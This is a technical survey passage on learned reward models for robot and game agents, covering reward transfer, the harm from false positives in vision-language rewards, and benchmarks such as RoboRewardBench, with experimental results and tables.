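Fu, Luo and Levine tested the reuse of learned rewards in a small maze. The path to the goal went around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side in the test. Agents trained on rewards that depended on both states and actions took the old path, which was now a dead end. Their method, AIRL, can learn a reward that depends only on the state and put the shaping in a separate part, which they discard before reusing the reward. Agents trained on this state-only reward consistently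 reached the goal in the new maze.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to crawl forward on the other two and scored 130.3. A policy copied from GAIL scored −58.8 and did not move forward. Retraining on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward still worked on the changed robot, but much less well than the true reward. The guarantee for state-only rewards also requires the true reward to depend only on the state, so it would not cover an instruction such as "push the door gently", where the action matters.

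### Learning from more than one environment

Another way to separate the goal from the route is to collect demonstrations in several environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that demonstrations from two environments can be enough to learn a reward that transfers to any other, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two.

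A counterexample shows why a small difference is not enough. An expert prefers one of two states, but its actions have almost no effect on which one it reaches. Its behaviour therefore reveals almost nothing about its goal, and even a reward with the opposite sign explains the demonstrations well. In a new environment where actions do control the state, an agent trained on that reward avoids the state the expert preferred.

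*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environments in which to collect demonstrations. It first requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn, then picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Its guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler to learn than a reward based on images and sentences.

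Without such variety or other restrictions, there may be no guarantee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, then for some kinds of training data the learned reward can take essentially any value wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the negative results to a change in the discount factor.

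LC-RL's training houses had many layouts, which may have helped its reward transfer. Fu and colleagues did not vary the number of houses, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The theorems concern changes in what actions do, but new instructions add a different problem, because the reward network has to give sensible scores to sentences and scenes unlike its training data.

### New tasks for robot arms

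Three later projects tested learned rewards on robot tasks. All three added the learned reward to a sparse success signal from a program or a person, so their results show how much a learned dense reward adds to that signal, but not that the learned reward can replace it.

In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score how well a video matches a task description. Training raises the scores of matching pairs above those of mismatched ones, and penalises any fall in the score as a successful video progresses. They trained it on videos from 40 Meta-World tasks and held out the other ten. Four of those ten were too hard to learn even with Meta-World's handwritten dense reward, so the main test used the other six.

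For each task, a new policy learned from the exact positions of the objects. Its reward was the video score plus 50 times the programmed success reward, so that success would outweigh errors in the score. The researchers recorded success rates at the point in training where policies trained with the handwritten dense reward solved the task at least 98% of the time. At that point, policies trained with the combined reward succeeded 72% of the time, against 41% with the success reward alone. Adding the video score therefore closed roughly half of the gap between the success reward and the handwritten dense reward.

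Other learned rewards did worse in the same test, although the researchers had adapted them to the same 40 tasks. Adding LIV to the sparse reward gave 39%, Voltron 29% and R3M 16%, all below the 41% for the sparse reward alone. Adding a dense reward that transfers badly can therefore lower performance.

Alakuijala and colleagues also trained a version on about 698,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of data from many real robots, without any Meta-World videos. Across 25 tasks, the success rate was 63% with this version and 58% with sparse reward. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. The difference was larger on the 13 harder tasks, at 72% against 62%.

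In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained their reward model to predict progress. Frame t of a successful video with T frames has the target t/T, and a video paired with the wrong instruction has the target 0. To produce failures without recording any, they played part of a video backward. If a 100-frame video of a robot lifting a cup runs to frame 60 and then back to frame 40, the robot appears to put the cup back down, and the target rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.4.

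The model learned from five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether its scores ranked failures, near-successes and successes in the right order on each of 17 other tasks, such as closing a door after training on opening one. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.56 without the backward videos and to 0.18 without the Meta-World demonstrations. The reward model could handle new tasks, but it still needed data from the same environment. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) criticises this requirement and proposes a method for settings with only a handful of demonstrations.

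The researchers then trained policies on eight of the 17 tasks, choosing ones where the pretrained policy already behaved reasonably. After 100,000 steps, ReWiND's success rate was 79%, compared with about 40% for Video-Language Critic and nearly zero for sparse reward. The pretrained policy also scored nearly zero without further training. These figures leave out the best quarter and the worst quarter of the runs, so a method could fail every run on two of the eight tasks without affecting its score.

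This is better evidence than the house experiment that a reward can carry over where a policy does not. The sparse-reward agent had the same policy design, amount of practice and success bonus as ReWiND's agent, but no progress reward. Zhang and colleagues did not include a programmed dense reward, however, so the comparison cannot show whether the progress reward had to be learned.

On a real robot with two arms, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, while Video-Language Critic raised it from 8% to 10%. Two of the five were training tasks, and the changes in the other three were fairly small. In one, the robot had practised putting the orange cup on the red plate, and the test placed the plate farther away. Another changed the wording to "fruit-colored object", and the third added clutter around a bin. A person watched the robot and supplied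 the success bonus. As in the houses, the result also depended on what the policy could already do, and ReWiND didn't help when the policy confidently performed the wrong task.

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on Meta-World's handwritten dense rewards, much as Fu and colleagues did with reward regression. The model receives two camera images and an instruction. It learns to rank the states in each pair as the handwritten reward does, without having to match its exact values.

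The researchers held out one task, closing a drawer, and trained on opening it. The share of pairs in the right order fell from 93% on the training tasks to 51% on the held-out task, about what guessing would give. They attribute the fall partly to the handwritten reward for closing the drawer, which is almost always zero during random movement, while the model's scores keep changing. Agreement within each attempt was better on expert attempts, with a Kendall's tau of 0.72, compared with 0.94 on the training tasks (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). A new agent's early attempts look more like random movement than like an expert's, so the weaker result matters more for learning from scratch.

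Krack and colleagues trained policies only on eight tasks from the reward model's training data. They kept the programmed success reward and used the model's score as a potential for shaping. Policies trained with the sparse reward alone solved some tasks, including closing a window. Most tasks needed either the shaped reward or the handwritten dense one, and no policy solved the assembly task with any of the rewards. Krack and colleagues did not train a policy to close the drawer, the task on which the model's scores were least reliable. Shaping would limit the harm from those scores, but it is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only if the potential depends on the true state, and a camera image can miss part of that state.

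## Experiments on errors in learned rewards

The harm from a reward model's errors depends partly on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent completes its task in 5% of attempts, and the model rewards 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the model rewards 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so only about a third of the rewards go to successes. If the agent later succeeds half the time, the same model rewards 450 successes and 50 failures, so 90% of the rewards go to successes.

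In general, if the model accepts a fraction f of failures and rejects a fraction m of successes, the deserved share of the rewards at success rate p is

(1 − m)p / [(1 − m)p + f(1 − p)]

The model's precision is the share of the attempts it accepts that are real successes. Its recall is the share of successes it accepts, or 1 − m, where m is the share it rejects. To reach 90% precision when the agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, the model could accept only about 0.5% of failures instead of 10%. A model that does well on a balanced test can therefore give mostly false rewards to an agent that rarely succeeds.

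Lee and Wagenmaker give examples of both errors from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. It gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and two out of five to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed. They note that the first error can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while the second weakens the learning signal.

### Similarity rewards in three games

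*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tested VLM rewards in three games where the ordinary reward is sparse. In Minigrid's "Go To Seq" tasks, the agent must touch at least three objects in the right order across nine rooms. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game about collecting keys and avoiding deadly falls. Crafter is a 2D survival game similar to Minecraft.

The agent followed a written walkthrough, one sentence at a time. A VLM encoded the agent's behaviour and the current sentence as vectors, and the agent received a reward based on their cosine similarity. This reward was added to the game's own.

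The researchers tried two such reward models: Pixl2R, which uses only the latest frame, and ELLM-, which uses changes in the scene over several frames. Both used CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, which the researchers fine-tuned on expert play. They compared these rewards with DEIR, a novelty bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and ignores the instructions. All agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores below combine an agent's success rates on all the subtasks.

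| Added to the game's own reward | Minigrid | Montezuma's Revenge | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.9 | 0.151 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 55.5 | 0.174 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 12.4 | 0.142 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 19.4 | 0.150 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 17.3 | 0.176 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty bonus | 30.9 | 0.178 | 11.8 |

In Minigrid, agents with either VLM reward did worse than agents with the sparse reward alone. Adding Pixl2R to the novelty bonus also cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3.

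The results from the other two games are harder to interpret. The Montezuma scores are all close to zero. The Crafter walkthrough gave a fixed series of steps toward mining a diamond but no advice on what to do when zombies attacked, and the researchers found that it held the agent back. Even an accurate reward for following it might have lowered the score.

In Minigrid, the model often rewarded the agent before it reached the goal (a false positive) and often failed to reward it for getting there (a false negative). The researchers attribute the false negatives to Minigrid's abstract shapes, which look nothing like the images CLIP was trained on.

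To see what the similarity score was missing, the researchers took recordings that matched their instructions and altered them in several ways:

- They played the recording backward.
- They negated the instruction, for example by adding "do not".
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the recordings or the instructions.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then cut one of the recordings or one of the instructions.

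The altered pairs still scored highly, even though training had included similar pairs as negative examples. One of these tests is questionable, because a recording of two completed tasks fulfils an instruction that mentions only the first. The other results show that the score depends too little on order and outcome, so an agent could earn a reward for closing a door when the instruction was to open it.

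During training, agents in Montezuma's Revenge collected rewards across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. In Crafter, about 98% of the pairs that the reward model accepted in testing were correct, but agents trained on its rewards still did badly. The researchers blame this on situations that differed from the model's training data.

### Adding each kind of error separately

The researchers then replaced the VLM with a program that had access to the true state of the game, to control the errors. One version left out x% of the rewards for reaching subgoals. Another gave all of those rewards, plus a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. These false positives lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did.

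However, the same x% represents different amounts of error in the two versions. On a map with ten subgoals and 1,000 locations, 10% would mean one missing reward in the first version and 100 extra rewards in the second.

Another experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and a different novelty bonus, RND. The table shows how often agents reached the exit and the area under their reward curve, which is larger when they learn faster.

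| Added to the game's own reward | Area under the curve | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All runs failed | 0% |
| Accurate instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and accurate instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and instruction reward with near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and instruction reward in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

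In the near-miss version, the agent earned a small reward anywhere within a fixed distance of a target. It visited dead ends more often, because an agent falling off a cliff could pass close enough to a target to earn the reward.

In the last version, the agent could earn the reward for a later instruction without completing the earlier ones. It kept trying to "walk left to the door" without the key it needed to get through. Completing every instruction in order would still have earned the most reward, but the false positives kept the agent from finding that policy.

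The researchers treat the agent with only a novelty bonus as an extreme case of false negatives, since it never receives an instruction reward. It learned much faster than the agents with false positives, and the researchers take this as evidence that false positives do more harm. But without the novelty bonus, removing the instruction reward cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, so false negatives are much less harmful when the agent has another reason to explore.

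Agents that used the accurate instruction reward without the novelty bonus learned more slowly than agents that used the novelty bonus alone. The agents with only the novelty bonus found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, while the walkthrough led the others along a longer route over a ladder and a conveyor belt.

### The argument for pessimistic estimates

The paper also offers a theoretical argument that overestimating progress is worse than underestimating it. It treats the VLM reward as a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the optimal value function V*(s). The agent then learns from the reward

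r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − β)γ E[h(s′)]

with a discount factor of βγ instead of γ. Here β is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller β makes the agent plan less far ahead and rely more on h.

The agent's shortfall compared with the best policy has two parts, one from imperfect learning and one from using the heuristic. The second part, the bias, is at most (1 − β)γ(B₁ + B₂), where

- B₁ is the discounted sum of V* − h over the states that the best policy visits
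- B₂ is the discounted sum of h − Ṽ* over the states that the agent visits, with Ṽ* the best possible value under the altered reward and discount

A heuristic h is pessimistic if, in every state s, some action has an expected reward plus discounted value of h at the next state that is at least h(s). Then h never exceeds Ṽ*, so B₂ cannot be positive and B₁ alone bounds the bias.

A single false positive can break this condition. If the agent receives a reward for picking up a key it has not picked up, it still has to go back for the key, so it is farther from the goal than h implies. B₂ can then grow because training draws the agent toward such states.

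The researchers assume that particular states mark the completion of each instruction, which lets them turn a score for a whole stretch of behaviour into a function of the current state. To explain why accurate instruction rewards help, they also assume that the walkthrough divides learning into shorter stages without much detour. They model learning from a sparse reward as a random walk, whose duration grows with the square of the distance. Covering a distance of 10 would then take about 100 units of time in one stretch, but about 20 in five equal stages.

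These results compare upper bounds, and a higher bound does not prove that an agent will do worse. False negatives may also do harm, because they lower h, which increases B₁. The researchers acknowledge that their long, very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that partial credit can help exploration if the estimate stays conservative.

### A reward that pays once

Their remedy, called BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), replaces the continuous similarity reward with a single payment for each instruction:

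1. The researchers score a set of recordings that really do match their instructions, and set a threshold that about 90% of them pass.
2. The agent earns nothing until its similarity score passes the threshold. It then earns one reward and moves on to the next instruction.
3. The algorithm reduces that reward by the fraction of steps on which the same instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training.

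If an instruction passed on 2% of the earlier steps, the reward is 0.98. If it passed on 60%, which suggests that the model accepts almost anything, the reward is 0.4.

The threshold limits false negatives to about 10%, at least on recordings like those in the calibration set. It sets no such limit on false positives, because that set contains no failures.

In Minigrid, the one-time reward raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2, and the reduction for frequent rewards raised it to 37.5, compared with 24.9 for the sparse reward alone. Adding the novelty bonus raised the score to 57.7, but the novelty bonus by itself scored 55.5. In that combination, the corrected VLM reward no longer lowered the score but added little.

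The combination helped more in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0.267, against 0.174 for the novelty bonus alone. In Crafter, the one-time reward raised Pixl2R's score from 9.4 to 10.7, but reducing frequent rewards lowered it to 7.95. Crafter agents have to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive, so a frequent reward is not necessarily false. Every version with a VLM reward scored below the 16.8 reached with the game's own reward.

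### When success and failure rise together

The agents in these games did worse, so the researchers could tell that something was wrong. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found errors that are harder to notice because the agent's success rate rises at the same time.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a frozen VLM-based reward model that estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task.

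The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome. The researchers also ran several of the trained policies on a real robot, without further training.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
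| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | Not tested | Not tested |

With either learned reward, the robot opened the correct drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer much more often. With the programmed reward, only correct openings clearly increased. The policy, training algorithm and task were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

The usual test of a reward model had not revealed the problem. Before training, a randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen failure, but only a 54% chance of outscoring a wrong-drawer failure. The first figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer scored those low.

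Those easy cases also explain why the error grew. With a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, training ideally multiplies that policy's probability of each attempt by exp(R/η), where R is the attempt's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller η means stronger training.

Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures each make up 15% of attempts and score 0.6, while other failures make up 70% and score 0.1. With η = 0.5, successes and wrong-drawer failures both rise to 27%. If the reward model instead scored wrong-drawer failures at 0.1, successes would rise to 32% and wrong-drawer failures would fall to 12%. An outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the alternatives it can replace, even if it scores no higher than success.

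Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training on another task, in which the robot had to stack one of two cubes on a block. They predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

They also fixed this problem by redrawing each simulated attempt with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its starting position, then having Robometer score the new images. An open upper drawer no longer counted as progress. After training on these scores, the simulated robot succeeded 31.3% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 16.0% of the time, about the same as with the programmed reward. This method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene, so it would be harder to use when training directly on camera footage.

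### Can early false positives help?

These results seem to conflict with Bahdanau and colleagues' suggestion that AGILE's early false positives acted as a curriculum, but the experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Bahdanau and colleagues | *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Retrained on the agent's own states | Frozen | Frozen |
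| False positives | Common early, rare later | Persist | Persist |
| Task | One arrangement of blocks, 30 steps | Many instructions in order | One drawer or one stack |
| Result | Faster learning than with the programmed reward | Slower learning, sometimes failure | More successes and more wrong-object failures |

AGILE takes its negative examples from the agent's own states, so retraining the reward model can correct false positives. A frozen reward model keeps rewarding a wrong state even if the agent repeatedly exploits the error.

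Retraining does not always correct these errors, though. When Bahdanau and colleagues used too large a share of the agent's states as negative examples, false positives increased as training went on.

Task length may matter too. In the block world, an agent that has put a block in nearly the right place can usually fix its mistake in a few moves, but in Montezuma's Revenge, a position close to the target on the screen may be halfway down a cliff. The near-miss rewards in that game surrounded the targets, as a curriculum would require, and still slowed learning. A long series of instructions also gives the agent more places to get stuck. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need examples of bad behaviour, found that three recent models failed as tasks became more complex.

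However, persistent false positives can mislead an agent even in a short task. The drawer task involves a single action, and the robot still learned to open the wrong drawer.

The controlled experiments in Montezuma's Revenge and the drawer task are good evidence that persistent false positives can slow learning or teach the wrong behaviour. It is still conjecture that AGILE's early false positives helped, or that they did no lasting harm because of retraining. Repeating the near-miss experiment in Montezuma's Revenge while gradually shrinking the rewarded area around each target would test the role of persistence. If the agent then learned faster than with an accurate reward throughout, temporary false positives could help even in a long task.

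### Stricter acceptance in 2026

Several groups that trained robot policies in 2026 made their reward models stricter. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a video model to simulate attempts at tasks such as stacking blocks and drawing a circle. A VLM picked out the successful ones, and the policy learned to imitate them.

When the researchers simply asked the VLM whether each attempt had succeeded, it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures in a hand-labelled sample. The starting policy drew a circle successfully 22% of the time. At these rates, only about 30% of the accepted attempts would be real successes. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the VLM gave the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this greatly reduced false positives.

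A strict threshold suits this method because the video model can generate another attempt to replace a rejected success, whereas the policy learns to imitate every failure that passes the threshold. After two rounds, average success on five real-robot tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

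The video model can also cause false positives, even if the VLM judges every video correctly. When the researchers fine-tuned the video model only on expert demonstrations, its videos showed success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. After they added the policy's own attempts to the training data, this happened in one of 20.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, also trained policies inside a video model, but with GRPO. They wanted the reward to have high precision, so that false positives wouldn't steer the policy, and enough recall for the policy to learn. They had a VLM judge each attempt five times and gave a reward only if it answered "success" at least four times.

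Voting mainly removes errors that the VLM makes inconsistently. If the VLM accepts a certain failure 30% of the time, that failure gets at least four votes out of five only about 3% of the time. A failure it accepts 95% of the time gets at least four votes about 98% of the time.

The researchers added a second check for false successes in the video. They replayed the robot's actions in the video model with different random noise and discarded the attempt if the VLM judged the new video a failure. This raised average success across four groups of LIBERO tasks from 49.4% to 52.3%. The largest gain, five percentage points, was on the longest tasks, probably because errors in the video accumulate over time.

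Wang and colleagues also trained a small success classifier on ten demonstrations for each group of tasks. At a threshold of 0.9 it accepted almost nothing, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5. Policies trained on its rewards then averaged 31.7%, down from 43.4% at the start. With so little training data, the classifier could not reliably tell successes from failures, and changing the threshold did not fix that.

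Giving the VLM more detailed instructions for judging a robot also made it too strict. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time and the reward model accepts only a quarter of its successes, 5% of attempts are correctly rewarded. Assuming no false positives, the share of groups of eight attempts that contain both rewarded and unrewarded attempts would fall from 83% to 34%.

A threshold also cannot remove a false positive that scores higher than a real success without removing the success too. Robometer's published training method ends an episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. Raising the threshold could have removed more successes than failures.

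Improving the score itself is another option. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, identified three faults in similarity rewards on Meta-World tasks and changed the reward to address each one:

- **Viewpoint:** CLIP's image vectors grouped by camera angle instead of by task. The researchers fine-tuned the encoder on 500 images to separate the scene from the angle.
- **Progress:** The similarity often fell while an expert was getting closer to the goal. They divided each task into stages and gave more weight to changes in the direction from a stage's starting image to its goal image.
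- **Meaning:** Instructions often matched images of other tasks almost as well as their own. They set a threshold from the scores in the agent's first 10,000 steps, then reduced rewards below it and increased those above it.

BiMI sets its threshold using successes, whereas MARVL uses the agent's own early behaviour, which is mostly failures. MARVL's threshold therefore limits how often an untrained agent earns a large reward by accident. It may not work as well later, when the agent reaches states it did not encounter early on.

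The researchers added this reward to the sparse success reward and tested it on eight simulated tasks. On some, the policy matched or outperformed one trained with Meta-World's handwritten dense reward. Without the threshold, learning was slower on a door-opening task, and performance collapsed on a button-pressing task. Zhou and colleagues write that BiMI has not effectively solved the problem of false positives, but they did not include BiMI in their comparison.

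## Testing reward models against human labels

Before training a robot on a learned reward, researchers need to know how often that reward is wrong. Lee and Wagenmaker created RoboRewardBench, a benchmark of 2,831 recorded episodes from 14 types of robot, and compared the scores of 22 vision-language models with human-checked scores. They also trained two reward models, RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and used the larger one to train a real robot arm.

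### Turning successful videos into failures

A reward model has to recognise failures, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations that people recorded for policies to imitate. Lee and Wagenmaker created examples of failure from successful videos in Open X-Embodiment in two ways.

One way was to keep the video and change the instruction. Suppose a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction becomes "place pepper in the shelf", the robot deserves partial credit for moving the pepper. If it becomes "clean the pot on the stove", the robot deserves none. This is hindsight relabelling in reverse. Language models write the new instructions in four steps:

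1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans instructions for which the same video would deserve 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3, writes one command for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands against the video and rejects inconsistent sets, which the models then write again.

The other way was to keep the instruction and cut the video short. If the video ends while the robot is still holding the pepper, the robot has made some progress but has not finished. GPT-5 mini checked the scores of these videos too.

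The researchers also used RoboArena, a collection of evaluations in which people ran policies on real robot arms and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The failures in it occurred naturally. The full training set had 45,072 examples, and no task description appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Errors on a five-point scale

The scores describe the final state of each episode:

- **1:** nothing relevant to the goal has changed
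- **2:** a small but insufficient change
- **3:** good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are not met
- **4:** one minor requirement is not met
- **5:** every requirement is met

Each model received the instruction and the video and predicted a score. The benchmark's measure is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted score − labelled score|

An error of 1 means predictions are off by one point on average. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always predicted 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table gives the errors of some of the 22 models.

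| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The overall score is an equally weighted average over 23 robot datasets. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes but only one twenty-third of the score. The rest of the score comes from successful demonstrations and failures made from them, so the overall ranking depends mostly on artificial failures. RoboReward's training cut the error of Qwen3-VL 8B by 0.227 on the whole benchmark but by only 0.079 on RoboArena.

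Error also varies widely between datasets, which the average does not show. RoboReward 8B's error ranges from 0.100 on one dataset to 1.394 on another. On Austin VIOLA, a set of household tasks such as making coffee, its error is 1.200, while Gemini 3 Flash, which ranks twelfth overall, has an error of 0.100. A laboratory choosing a reward model would learn more from a test on its own robot than from the overall ranking.

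The human labels are not fully independent. One person reviewed each test episode and could see the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it. The reviewer could only accept or reject the score, and the researchers discarded the rejected episodes. People who see a suggested answer may accept it too easily, and discarding the rejected episodes probably removed some of the hardest cases.

This procedure might also favour GPT-5 mini, which helped write and check the labels. GPT-5 mini came second, ahead of the larger GPT-5. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B but still beat GPT-5, so its high rank can't be only a product of the labelling.

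Mean absolute error weights every point of error equally. If a model scores ten episodes and is one point too low on eight of them, its error is 0.8. A model that gives 5 to two complete failures and scores the other eight correctly also has an error of 0.8, but it would do much more harm as a reward function, because the agent would receive the maximum score for failing.

### Training without the artificial failures

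To measure what the artificial failures contributed, Lee and Wagenmaker trained the 4B model again without some of its data.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures of either kind | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The researchers conclude that a general reward model needs a broad range of failures, which RoboArena's single type of robot cannot supply. But without the artificial failures, every training example from Open X-Embodiment has a score of 5, so the model can learn to give a 5 to anything that resembles those recordings. The test set also contains artificial failures, made from the same collections by the same method. Part of the increase from 0.845 to 1.450 therefore shows only that a model has to train on artificial failures to recognise them.

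Artificial failures made no clear difference on RoboArena's natural failures, perhaps because the training data already included 7,337 examples from RoboArena. They might help more with a robot that has no natural failures available, but this experiment does not test that.

### Learned success and learned progress in simulation

Lee and Wagenmaker chose a graded score over a binary one after an experiment in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict one of three rewards from a whole episode: success or failure, progress as a continuous value from 0 to 1, or progress in five levels. The simulator provided the training labels.

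They then used each learned reward to improve diffusion policies on three tasks, with three runs each. A diffusion policy turns random noise into a movement by refining it step by step. The training algorithm, DSRL, leaves the policy itself unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to more reward.

Both learned progress rewards trained policies nearly as well as the simulator's true binary reward. The learned binary reward did clearly worse. All of these rewards were given once, at the end of the episode, so the progress rewards' advantage over the learned binary reward did not come from more frequent feedback.

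One likely reason is that small mistakes change the reward less on a graded scale. A model that gives a success 4 points instead of 5 is off by a quarter of the reward's range, while a binary model that labels the same episode a failure is off by the whole range. The experiment did not include the simulator's true progress score as a reward, so it does not measure how much grading would help when the reward has no errors.

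Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, also found that progress worked best. They trained three versions of one vision-language model: one to estimate progress, one to judge whether the task was complete, and one to pick which of two frames was closer to the goal. On simulated tasks that the reward models had not trained on, all three improved the starting policy, and the progress reward improved it most. The comparison is somewhat biased towards progress, because the researchers also retrained the part of the progress model that processes images but left that part fixed in the other two.

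Lee and Wagenmaker next tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. They compared versions of the five-level model saved at several stages of its training, along with the original model without fine-tuning. They measured each version's error on held-out Robomimic episodes and used it to train policies until the policies' performance stopped improving. The correlation between accuracy and final policy performance was 0.83.

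That relationship is strong, but it was measured under favourable conditions. The versions came from one model, and the accuracy test used the same simulated tasks as policy training. Including very weak versions also widens the range of accuracy, which tends to raise a correlation. The result supports choosing a good version over a poor one, but it is weaker support for choosing between two good models by their scores on other people's robots.

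### Twenty trials on a real arm

The researchers used DSRL again in the real-robot experiment, which had a WidowX arm move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel in one task and pull a drawer open in the other. The policy practised for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 episodes, with rewards from either a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

They tested each policy 20 times. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

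| Reward used in training | Monkey: success | 95% interval | Drawer: success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1–24% | 10% | 3–30% |
| Human | 75% | 53–89% | 90% | 70–97% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 30–70% | 80% | 58–92% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 3–30% | 45% | 26–66% |

With 20 trials per task, the gap between the human reward and RoboReward could be due to chance on either task. Across both tasks, the human reward led to 33 successes in 40 trials and RoboReward to 26, a difference of about 18 percentage points with a margin of error of 19. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is less likely to be due to chance, at 26 successes against 11, or 38 points with a margin of 20. These margins cover only the variation between trials, and a second training run with the same reward could produce a better or worse policy.

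The rewards also differed in form, because the person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while both models gave scores from 1 to 5. The finer scale may have helped the models, as it did in simulation, and a person who used one might have trained a better policy. The human result is therefore not an upper limit. The comparison between RoboReward and Gemini avoids this problem because both used the same scale.

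To investigate Gemini's mistakes, Lee and Wagenmaker prompted it to describe the videos. It identified the objects correctly but misdescribed the events. Gemini had given 5 out of 5 to a video in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and it described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. It had given 2 out of 5 to a video in which the drawer was opened, and its description ended with the gripper about to grasp.

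### Ranking attempts at the same task

Other benchmarks test whether a reward model puts things in the right order. OpenGVL, a public leaderboard that Lee and Wagenmaker describe, covers six tasks and 14 models. It uses only successful expert videos and scores models on value-order correlation, which measures whether a model's progress estimates rise as the video goes on. A program that ignored the video and reported the elapsed time would get a perfect score.

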